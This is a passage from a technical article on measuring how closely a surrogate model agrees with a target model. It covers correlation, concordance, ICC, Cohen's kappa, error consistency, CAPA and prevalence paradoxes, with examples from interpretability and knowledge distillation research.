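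Language models can have the same problem. They usually choose each word at random according to the probabilities they calculate, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question with probability $p$ and otherwise "no", two of its answers match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 58% for $p = 0.7$. A surrogate with the same probabilities would also match the target only 58% of the time.

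A surrogate that always answered "yes" to this question would do better, matching the target 70% of the time. A consistent surrogate can therefore agree with a noisy target more often than the target agrees with itself, but no surrogate that answers independently can exceed 70% on this question.

Suppose the target always repeats its answer on 80% of inputs and splits 70 to 30 between two answers on the rest. It will agree with itself on 91.6% of inputs, and the best possible surrogate will agree with it on 94%. A surrogate with 92% agreement would be close to that maximum. If the target never changed its answers, the same 92% would mean a real difference on 8% of inputs.

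Researchers need to run the target at least twice on each input to tell these cases apart. Bland and Altman recommended the same design for instruments, and in 2003 they regretted that few researchers had adopted it.

Averaging repeated readings reduces noise, so it understates how much single readings differ between two meters. When Bland and Altman compared each person's average on one meter with their average on the other, the standard deviation of the differences fell from 38.8 to 33.2. Correcting this figure to reflect what a doctor who takes only one reading would see raised it to 37.7. Similarly, a surrogate may match the target's most common answer out of ten much more often than it matches the single answer a user receives.

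### Concordance and intraclass correlation

Some statisticians have tried to fix correlation instead of abandoning it. In 1989 Lawrence Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalises differences in average and in scale:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the two sets of readings, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $s_{xy}$ is their covariance. The coefficient is 1 only if the two readings in every pair are equal. In the payments example it is 0.93, lower than the ordinary correlation of 0.98, because the surrogate's scores are too high on average.

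The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The variance within items comes from differences between readings of the same item. Some versions of the ICC ignore a constant bias between instruments.

Neither coefficient would have revealed the problem with the peak flow meters. Lin's coefficient is 0.94 and the simplest version of the ICC is 0.95, calculated from the published readings. Lin's coefficient penalises differences in average and spread, and the meters barely differ in either.

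Both coefficients also depend on the range of the sample. Lin's coefficient is 0.88 for the 13 people below 500 and 0.89 for the four above, but 0.94 for all 17 together. In the ICC formula, adding more varied people increases the variance between items and moves the result towards 1. This makes sense if the aim is to tell people apart, since the same error matters less when people differ more, but a doctor can't learn from either coefficient how far off a reading may be.

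### Correlation as a measure of fidelity

Interpretability researchers still use correlation to judge surrogates. In *Petal-X* (2024), Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues built a simple formula to imitate SCORE2, a European model that predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They measured fidelity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the outputs, because a 2020 paper had proposed it as the most suitable measure. The correlation was 0.969 for men and 0.964 for women, compared with 0.947 and 0.949 for the printed charts that doctors already use, so the team judged the formula adequate.

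A formula that halved every patient's risk would have had the same rank correlation. This matters because one of the team's stated aims was to let users identify a patient's actual risk. To make its own formula easier to read, the team had also set the risk to zero for a 45-year-old non-smoker with the lowest blood pressure and cholesterol in the formula's range. SCORE2 gives such a patient a risk of 0.7% (women) or 1.3% (men). Such gaps may be harmless, but limits of agreement would have shown how large they get for other patients.

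Correlation has had a larger role in research on neurons, the small units of a neural network. A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what activates individual neurons in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL.

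*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains how the OpenAI team scored these descriptions. GPT-4 used a description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Together, the description and GPT-4 served as a surrogate for the neuron. A more direct test was to replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changed. That took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

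Ignoring scale is sensible here, since a description such as "activates on words about weather" doesn't specify the neuron's units. The range of the sample is a bigger problem. Most neurons are rarely active, so random texts contain few activations to predict. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activated the neuron most. This mixture makes a high correlation easier to get, as did Bland's choice of people with very different lungs.

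EleutherAI, a research group, argues that correlation scoring also favours descriptions that are too broad. Its example is a feature, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "activates on the word stop" covers every activation but also predicts many that never happen. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored as best explained. When the description implied that a neuron would activate, the neuron did so only 64% of the time.

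### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions of neurons. One test took the set of inputs that fit a correct description and added an equal number of random inputs, as if the description were too broad. A good score should fall. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when it was computed on a representative sample of inputs, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly. The failures were therefore due more to the choice of inputs than to the correlation coefficient.

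Another test checked, on neurons whose function was already known, whether each method scored the right descriptions above the wrong ones. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Spearman's rank correlation did worst, at 0.09. Most inputs neither activate a given neuron nor fit its description, so their order means little, yet it largely determines the rank correlation. Rank correlation is better suited to outputs like SCORE2's, which vary from patient to patient.

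Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another weakness in the OpenAI scores. They pool tokens from many passages, so a prediction can earn credit for recognising which passages activate the neuron, without identifying the right tokens within them. Chen separates the two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat b)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b\,\hat b}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between passage averages. The share of variance that lies between passages is $b$ for the real activations and $\hat b$ for the predicted ones. Robinson found the same confusion of groups and individuals in the census.

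Across 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would have scored 0.288. The comparison isn't fair, because no real description could supply those averages, but it shows that a score of 0.160 doesn't prove skill at predicting differences between tokens within a passage. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of the score separately.

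No single method has replaced correlation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes the most common automated test as predicting a feature's behaviour from its description, and *NeuronScope* (2026) still scores those predictions by correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adopted correlation as an improvement on most earlier studies with human raters, which had looked only at the inputs that activated a neuron most.

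Others ask a language model yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the model judges whether a passage would activate the feature, and in "fuzzing", whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses both, along with a test that strengthens or removes the feature and checks whether the text generated by the model being studied changes as the description implies. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also includes a causal test of this kind.

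The yes-or-no scores have their own flaws. In a large set of stored fuzzing tests, Chen found that passages that didn't activate the feature usually had more marked tokens than passages that did. A rule that counted the marks without using the description scored 96.9% when given the number of marks to expect, while the language models that were given the descriptions scored 83.8%. Removing this clue barely changed the score of the one original model that Chen could rerun, so the clue may not have distorted the published comparisons.

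van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked repeatability. They scored the same features several times and changed one part of the procedure at a time. When they reworded the descriptions, the ICC of the correlation scores was 0.86 for one language model and 0.93 for another. When they drew a different random set of example texts, it was −0.02 and −0.05, which is effectively zero. A feature's score on one set of examples said almost nothing about how it would rank on the next.

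An ICC of zero can mean that the scores are very noisy, or that the features are all described about equally well, so even a little noise changes their ranking. The ICC cannot distinguish these cases because it depends on both the noise and how much the features differ. The standard deviation of repeated scores for the same feature would show how large the noise is, in the units of the score.

### When correlation is enough

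Bland and Altman consider correlation useful for some purposes. It can help show whether two methods measure the same underlying quantity, and they accept it for repeated readings by one method if the sample is representative.

If only the order matters, a bias does no harm. A bank that can review three payments a day needs to know which three the target ranks highest, and in the invented example the surrogate ranks the same three highest. The rank correlation there is 0.96, about the same as for the SCORE2 formula. But the surrogate ranks F fourth and the target ranks G fourth, so a bank that could review four payments would miss one of the target's top four. Even a user who cares only about order should therefore check the part of the ranking that determines which payments get reviewed.

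Correlation can also be a fair measure when users are free to rescale the surrogate. If its log-odds were always half of the target's, doubling them would reproduce the target exactly. When two methods use different units, Bland and Altman recommend fitting a regression line that predicts the old method's reading from the new one's, then calculating a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the old reading should fall for a given new reading. If that interval is narrow enough for the purpose, the new method can replace the old one. For the ten payments, a fitted line predicts the target's log-odds to within about 1.3 near the middle of the range. When the predicted log-odds are 0, the target's probability of fraud could therefore be anywhere from about 21% to 79%, despite the correlation of 0.98.

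## How should agreement be corrected for chance?

Two models that are each 90% accurate on a two-answer task agree on 82% of inputs even if their errors are unrelated. Observing 82% agreement between them therefore shows nothing beyond their accuracies. The usual correction is to calculate the agreement expected by chance and count only the agreement above that level.

### Cohen's kappa and error consistency

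The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the standard correction in 1960, for two people who sort the same items into categories. Write $A$ for the observed agreement and $E$ for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement can't go above 100%, so it can exceed chance by at most $1-E$. Cohen's kappa is the observed excess as a fraction of that maximum:

$$\kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything lower.

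"Chance" here means that the two sets of answers are statistically independent. If the target gives answer $k$ on a share $t_k$ of inputs and the surrogate gives it on a share $s_k$, then both give it on a share $t_k s_k$ by chance, and

$$E = \sum_k t_k s_k$$

In *ALICE*, Anasashvili and Jeleskovic (2024) present software that uses kappa to compare simple models with complex ones, and they explain kappa with a clinical example. Two clinicians each gave a yes-or-no rating in 39 cases. Both said yes in 22 and no in 11, so they agreed on 84.6%. One said yes 24 times and the other 26, so their expected agreement by chance was 53.8%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.308) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (0.462), or 0.67.

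The same formula works if one first replaces every answer with "right" or "wrong". *Beyond accuracy* introduced this version under the name error consistency. For a target with accuracy $p$ and a surrogate with accuracy $q$, chance agreement is

$$E = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

For two models at 90% accuracy, $E$ is 0.82. If they agree on 98% of inputs, error consistency is 0.16/0.18, or 0.89, and the surrogate makes nine out of ten of the target's errors. If they agree on 82%, error consistency is 0 and the surrogate makes one in ten of the target's errors, the rate expected by chance. At the minimum possible agreement of 80%, the models share no errors and error consistency is −0.11.

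The correction changes the picture of the decision trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from neural networks. These scores follow from their published accuracies and fidelities:

| Task | Fidelity | Agreement if errors are independent | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 84.4% | 0.74 |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 71.9% | 0.79 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 86.5% | 0.44 |
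| Promoters | 85.7% | 80.5% | 0.27 |

The fidelity of the protein-coding tree is only 1.7 points below that of the heart disease tree, but its error consistency is little more than half as high. The protein-coding network and its tree are both so accurate that they would agree on 86.5% of examples even if their errors were unrelated.

*Beyond accuracy* used the measure to test image-recognition networks as models of human vision. People and 16 networks sorted pictures into 16 categories. The pictures included line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. Between networks and people, error consistency was close to zero for the line drawings and the combined images. Another network, CORnet-S, made much the same errors as an ordinary network, although other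 researchers had called it the best current model of part of the primate visual system.

Scoring above zero is easy, because the formula for chance treats all inputs as equally difficult. Any two competent models will tend to fail on the same blurred photographs, which raises their error consistency even if the models are unrelated. A stricter test is to train a separate model on the true labels and check whether the surrogate has higher error consistency with the target than that model does.

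### Answers or correctness?

On a task with two possible answers, comparing answers gives the same observed agreement as comparing their correctness. Only the agreement expected by chance differs, and it can differ a lot.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of the inputs, and each model is 90% accurate on both halves. Each model then says "yes" half of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of inputs, and kappa on answers is 0.64 while error consistency is 0. The 0.64 comes entirely from both models usually being right. If they instead agree on 98% of inputs, kappa is 0.96 and error consistency is 0.89.

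Kappa on answers measures how much better the surrogate predicts the target's answers than a baseline that uses only how often the target gives each answer. That may be enough for an overseer who wants to predict the target's answers and doesn't care why the prediction works. But a model trained on the true labels, without any data from the target, can also have a high kappa.

Error consistency measures how much more the surrogate agrees with the target than an equally accurate model would if its errors were unrelated to the target's. It is more useful for finding out why the target fails, but it requires the true answers, which people often don't have. A bank may never learn whether a payment that its model held back was fraudulent, and then it can compute kappa only on the two models' answers.

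### A rare flag

Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose the target reads 10,000 inputs and flags 100 of them as dangerous. The surrogate also flags 100, and 40 inputs are on both lists:

| | Surrogate flags | Surrogate doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Target doesn't flag | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

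The flag rates match exactly, and the models agree on 98.8% of inputs. Yet the surrogate misses 60 of the target's 100 flags.

Two models that each flagged 1% of inputs independently would agree on 98.02% of all inputs, because both would leave nearly everything unflagged. The surrogate agrees with the target on 98.8%, so kappa on answers is 0.0078/0.0198, or 0.39. A surrogate that never flagged anything would have higher agreement, 99.0%, but its kappa would be 0.

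One can also skip the chance correction and report agreement separately for inputs the target flags and inputs it doesn't. Positive agreement is the share of the target's flagged inputs that the surrogate also flags, here 40%. Negative agreement is the share of the target's unflagged inputs that the surrogate also leaves unflagged, here 99.4%.

These two figures can still make a surrogate look better than it is. If a surrogate flags 300 inputs, including 90 of the 100 that the target flags, its positive agreement is 90% and its negative agreement is 97.9%. But only 30% of its flags match the target's, and anyone who plans to act on those flags needs to know that too.

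Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti used a symmetrical version of positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both raters. For the surrogate with 300 flags, it gives 180/400, or 45%. The two versions are equal when both models flag the same number of inputs.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

A kappa of 0.39 has no obvious meaning on its own. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give it one. Imagine a surrogate that copies the target's answer with probability $c$. Otherwise it answers at random, giving each answer as often as the target does. Copied answers always match, and the rest match at the chance rate, so

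$$A = c + (1-c)E$$

Subtracting $E$ from both sides gives $A - E = c(1-E)$, and dividing by $1-E$ gives $\kappa = c$, so kappa is the probability of copying.

The surrogate in the rare-flag example therefore agrees with its target as often as one that copies 39% of the target's answers and flags 1% of the remaining inputs at random. Such a surrogate would match about 39 of the target's 100 flags by copying and about one more by chance, which gives the 40 shared flags. When two models flag equally often and flags are rare, as here, chance produces few shared flags, so kappa is close to positive agreement.

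The result helps interpret kappa but doesn't describe how a real surrogate works. A surrogate might contain one of the target's rules and lack another, so that it matches every flag of one kind and none of another. Its kappa could also be 0.39, and nobody could tell from the score which kind it misses.

If the two models give each answer at different rates, kappa is the copying probability multiplied by a correction factor:

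$$\kappa = c \cdot \frac{1-\sum_k t_k^2}{1-\sum_k t_k s_k}$$

For error consistency, the possible answers are "right" and "wrong". If the target has 90% accuracy and the surrogate has 80%, the numerator is $1-(0.81+0.01)$, or 0.18, and the denominator is $1-(0.72+0.02)$, or 0.26, so the factor is 0.69. A surrogate that copies half of the target's successes and failures then has an error consistency of 0.35 rather than 0.5.

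The factor depends on which model copies the other. It would be 1.23 if the target copied the surrogate. For validation, the natural choice is to treat the surrogate as the copier, because it should reproduce the target.

The factor is always 1 if the target is right on exactly half of the inputs. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a set of inputs like this when comparing several models with one reference (in their case, human observers), so that a model's score doesn't fall just because it is more accurate. But a set on which the target fails half of the time may look nothing like the inputs it receives in use.

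### The ceiling from unequal accuracies

Unequal accuracies limit agreement to $1-(p-q)$, where $p$ is the higher accuracy and $q$ the lower, so error consistency can't reach 1 either. Its highest possible value is

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2q(1-p)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

For a target with 90% accuracy, the ceiling falls quickly as the surrogate gets worse:

| Surrogate's accuracy | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible error consistency |
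|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.29 |

A surrogate at the ceiling makes all of the target's errors and adds some of its own. Klein and colleagues show that error consistency is 0 when only one model is perfect, however accurate the other is, because the two can have no errors in common. When both are perfect, the formula divides by zero.

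Some statisticians would remove the ceiling by rescaling kappa between its lowest and highest possible values. That makes sense for studying the pattern of errors separately from their number. It is less suitable for validating a surrogate, because a surrogate that is ten points less accurate than its target gives a different answer on at least 10% of inputs, yet rescaling could give it a perfect score. Reporting the ceiling next to kappa avoids this problem and still shows how much of a low score comes from the gap in accuracy.

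The ceiling complicates comparisons between people and networks. People tend to have similar accuracies, while networks often do much better or much worse than people, so human pairs have a higher ceiling. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with human observers and found that people were still more consistent with each other than with the networks, but that many of the differences between networks were within the margin of error.

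The same caution applies to *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which tested 45 vision models on silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of the 34 were as consistent with people's errors as people were with each other. The other 30 had a median score of 78% of the human level. Athreya and Malladi argue that this shortfall is not an artefact, because accuracy does not determine the score. But accuracy does limit the maximum score, which falls as a model becomes more accurate than the people, so part of the shortfall may only reflect the models making fewer mistakes. The four exceptions show that a model can beat human accuracy and still reach the human level of consistency.

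### Different wrong answers

With more than two possible answers, error consistency has another weakness, because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one model calls a car a truck and the other calls it a dog.

This affected a comparison in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021). They tested two designs of image-recognition network, the older ResNet and the newer Vision Transformer, on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The Vision Transformer had higher error consistency with people. Tuli and colleagues then counted how often each of the 16 categories was mistaken for each of the others, which gives 240 kinds of error. By this measure, the ResNet was closer to people.

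Their second measure again uses totals, though, and two sets of errors can have the same totals even if they have no pictures in common. Validating a surrogate requires a measure that compares the actual answers on each input.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa but computes both terms from the probabilities that the models give to each option. On question $i$, let $t_i(k)$ be the target's probability for option $k$ and $s_i(k)$ the surrogate's. Observed agreement is

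$$A_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k t_i(k)\,s_i(k)$$

This is how often the two answers would match if each model picked its answer at random according to its probabilities. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

For chance agreement, let $\bar t$ and $\bar s$ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let $m_i$ be the number of options in question $i$. Then

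$$E_p = \bar t\,\bar s + (1-\bar t)(1-\bar s)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i-1}$$

The first term is the chance that both models are right. In the second, $(1-\bar t)(1-\bar s)$ is the chance that both are wrong, and the last factor is the chance that two unrelated wrong answers are the same. With four options there are three wrong ones, so they coincide one time in three. CAPA is then

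$$\kappa_p = \frac{A_p-E_p}{1-E_p}$$

Cohen's formula would instead calculate chance agreement from how often each model answers A, B, C or D. Goel and colleagues reject this for multiple-choice questions because the letters are arbitrary, and shuffling the options would change the result.

The CAPA paper gives an example with two models and two questions, each with two options. On the first question, one model gives the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3. On the second, the first model gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The first option is correct on the first question, and the second option is correct on the second. Both models' top choices are therefore right on the first question and wrong on the second, which gives an error consistency of 1. CAPA uses the probability that the models choose the same option, which is 0.66 on the first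 question and 0.56 on the second, an average of 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.21.

Whether two models choose the same wrong answer matters more when there are four options. Suppose two models are right on the same 60 questions out of 100 and wrong on the other 40, but never choose the same wrong option. Error consistency is 1 because the models are right and wrong on the same questions. If each model gives all its probability to one option, CAPA's observed agreement is 0.60 and its chance agreement is 0.36 plus a third of 0.16, or 0.413, so CAPA is 0.32.

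Using probabilities, unlike distinguishing between different wrong answers, can give an exact copy of the target a lower score than a less faithful surrogate. For example, if a target always gives 80% to its preferred option out of two, and that option is right on 90% of questions, an exact copy would score only 0.17. A surrogate that preferred the same options but gave them 100% would score 0.35, although its probabilities are wrong on every question.

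Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA is always below 1 and don't see this as a fault. They want two confident models that agree to count as more alike than two hesitant ones, which is reasonable when the worry is that two models will make the same mistake. A measure for validating surrogates, however, should give an exact copy of the target the highest score. If only the target's top answers matter, CAPA can be computed with each top answer given a probability of 1, so that an exact copy scores 1. If the target's confidence matters too, it is better to compare the probabilities directly, for example by their differences in log-odds.

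Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Two capable models from different companies may therefore score well above zero without any special connection, so such a score is weak evidence that a particular open model is a good stand-in for a closed one.

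### The dispute over prevalence

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa that its users have disagreed about ever since. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with invented tables of 100 cases.

The first paradox is that kappa can be low when agreement is high. In one table, two raters agree on 85 cases (40 positive, 45 negative), and kappa is 0.70. In a second, they again agree on 85 cases (80 positive, 5 negative), but kappa is 0.32. In a third, they agree on 90 cases, all positive, and kappa is −0.05.

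The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the raters' yes rates differ more. Suppose a target outputs yes in 60 of 100 cases, and two surrogates each agree with it in 60 of the 100. One surrogate outputs yes 70 times and has a kappa of 0.13. The other outputs yes only 30 times and has a kappa of 0.26. The second surrogate's yes rate is further from the target's, so less agreement is expected by chance, and the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa.

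The second result is less odd given that a yes from the surrogate with 30 yeses is more informative about the target than a yes from the surrogate with 70. When the first surrogate outputs yes, the target does too in 25 of 30 cases (83%). For the other surrogate, the figure is 45 of 70 (64%), only slightly above the target's overall rate of 60%.

The first paradox has caused more trouble, since many things that people want to detect are rare. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives how kappa depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are really positive. Treat the target's flags as the truth, and suppose the surrogate matches the target on a share $h$ of flagged inputs and on the same share of unflagged ones. (Statisticians call these two shares sensitivity and specificity.) If the target flags a share $\pi$ of inputs,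 then

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)}{(2h-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)+(1-h)/2}$$

With $h = 0.9$, kappa is 0.80 when the target flags half of the inputs and 0.14 when it flags 1%. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases.

Critics of kappa find this unacceptable because the surrogate treats each kind of input exactly as before, and only the mix of inputs has changed. Two research groups that test the same surrogate on different data could publish very different scores.

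But the fall in kappa reflects a difference that an overseer who relied on the surrogate's flags would notice. Out of 10,000 inputs at 1% prevalence, the surrogate flags 90 of the 100 that the target flags, and also 990 that the target does not. Only one in twelve of the surrogate's flags matches the target's, whereas nine in ten would match at 50% prevalence.

The critics have proposed several replacements. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, which Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993. It sets chance agreement to 50% for any two-answer task, so it equals $2A-1$, where $A$ is raw agreement. This removes the effect of prevalence, but the result provides no information beyond $A$ itself.

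Gwet offers a fuller argument for another measure, AC1. On this account, only an unknown share of ratings involves guesswork, and the correction should remove only the agreement that guesses produce. A rater who guesses between two categories agrees with the other rater half of the time. To estimate how often raters guess, Gwet uses the average share of cases that they call positive, $\bar\pi$. If it is close to 50%, the ratings look like coin tosses. If it is close to 0 or 1, they don't. This gives

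$$E = 2\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)$$

Chance agreement is then at most 50%, and it shrinks towards zero as flags become rare, whereas for kappa it grows towards 100%.

Gwet motivates AC1 with two raters who classified 125 people. Both called 118 of them positive, and they disagreed about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but a close relative of kappa is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition would suggest. AC1 is 0.94. However, the raters never agreed that anyone was negative, so if the goal was to find the negatives, the score near zero describes their agreement better.

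AC1 also assumes that a rater who isn't guessing puts the case in the correct category, which is a poor assumption for surrogates. A surrogate that lacks one of the target's rules doesn't guess on the inputs where that rule applies. It consistently and wrongly leaves them unflagged.

The measures come apart clearly on the rare-flag example. The table compares the original surrogate with two others, one that never flags anything and one that matches the target on 90% of both flagged and unflagged inputs:

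| | 100 flags, 40 shared | No flags | 1,080 flags, 90 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98.8% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | 40% | 0% | 90% |
| Negative agreement | 99.4% | 100% | 90% |

The adjusted kappa and AC1 do not reveal the original surrogate's 60 missed flags, and both score it no better than a surrogate that never flags anything. Even two models that each flagged 1% of inputs at random would have an AC1 of 0.98. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which compares squared counts of agreement with the products of the raters' totals. It is also 0.99 for the original surrogate.

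These measures may suit a researcher when the two categories matter equally and most cases are easy, because they give a high score to two raters who nearly always agree. But an overseer looking for rare flags isn't using the surrogate for the 9,840 inputs that neither model flags.

Kappa avoids this mistake, but it still combines missed flags and false flags in one number. The surrogate with 1,080 flags has a lower kappa than the original one, although it catches 90 of the target's flags instead of 40. Someone who can afford to check 1,080 inputs and can't afford to miss a flag should choose it anyway. Feinstein and Cicchetti's own answer to the paradoxes was to report positive and negative agreement separately. Shankar and Bangdiwala regret that researchers seldom report several figures, and look for a better single one. For a surrogate with rare flags, the counts in the four cells take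 up no more space than a paragraph defending a coefficient, and readers can compute any of these measures from them. (With only 100 flagged inputs, all of the measures that depend on those inputs also have wide margins of error.)

### Verbal labels for kappa

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists values up to 0 as "poor", up to 0.20 as "slight", up to 0.40 as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate", up to 0.80 as "substantial", and above 0.80 as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic repeat the scale for comparing machine-learning models.

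The scale doesn't account for prevalence. A surrogate that matches its target on 90% of both flagged and unflagged inputs is in "substantial" agreement when the target flags half of the inputs and in "slight" agreement when it flags 1%. The scale also doesn't account for unequal accuracies. If the target is 90% accurate and the surrogate 60%, their error consistency can't rise above "fair", even if the surrogate makes all of the target's mistakes.

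The verbal label for a level of agreement also depends on the coefficient. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch scale is inappropriate for AC1. A researcher who ignored this could describe the original rare-flag surrogate as being in "fair" agreement with its target, using kappa, or in "almost perfect" agreement, using AC1. An overseer could not learn from either label that the surrogate had missed 60 of the target's 100 flags.

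## What have input-by-input tests of surrogates found?

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that student networks often gave different answers from their teachers, even when the two networks had the same design and the student could in principle have been an exact copy. Distillation trains the student on the teacher's own outputs, so it ought to produce surrogates that agree closely with their targets. Researchers have mostly judged distillation by the student's accuracy, but this paper measured agreement separately.

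### Students that beat their teachers

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and ResNet-56, an image-recognition network. The students were trained only on the teacher's probabilities for each category, not the true labels, so their training did not reward them for correcting the teacher.

In the simplest experiment, the teacher and the student were both single ResNet-56 networks. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 computer-generated pictures to the training set to give the student more of the teacher's outputs to imitate. Agreement on test photographs rose as they added pictures but stayed below 80%. With few added pictures, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and as agreement rose, its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. A student that copied every answer would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so a more accurate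 student must answer some inputs differently.

The same thing happened on other tasks. Some of the teachers here are ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks:

| Task and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews, five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet photographs, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
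| ImageNet photographs, five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

Because the film reviews have only two possible labels, these figures are enough to work out how often each model was right when they disagreed. With a single network as teacher, only the student was right on 7.3% of reviews, and only the teacher was right on 6.3%. The two models therefore disagree on 13.5% of reviews, although their accuracies differ by just one point. Error consistency is 0.58 for this pair and 0.69 for the five-network ensemble and its student.

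An ensemble is usually more accurate than any single network, so a student has more to gain from copying an ensemble. When the CIFAR-100 teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly along with its agreement. But the students that agreed most with an ensemble were not always the most accurate. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training images for students of a five-network ensemble. They reached the highest agreement, 86%, by blending pairs of images and softening the teacher's probabilities so that unlikely categories counted for more. Softening with only the usual flips and crops gave 84.5%.

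### The unrelated-teacher control

Agreement of 86% does not by itself show copying, because two good networks will agree on many photographs anyway. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second model agrees with the third more often than the first does because it is more accurate, not because it is a better copy.

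To solve this, they train a second student in the same way but from an unrelated teacher, then measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher. If the second student agrees with that teacher nearly as often as the first student does, most of the agreement comes from the students being good at the task.

Students trained to imitate a different model often agreed with the teacher nearly as well as the student trained on the teacher's outputs did.

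The control is stricter than the usual correction for chance, which assumes that errors are unrelated. Suppose a teacher and its student are both 75% accurate on 100 categories and agree on 86% of photographs. Unrelated errors would give about 56% agreement, so the student achieves 68% of the possible improvement over chance. But if the control, an unrelated teacher's student, agrees with the first teacher on 83% of photographs (an invented figure), the first student improves on it by only 3 of a possible 17 points, or 18%. Most of the agreement above chance would then occur without copying the first teacher, because the control has the same design and training procedure and tends to misclassify the same photographs.

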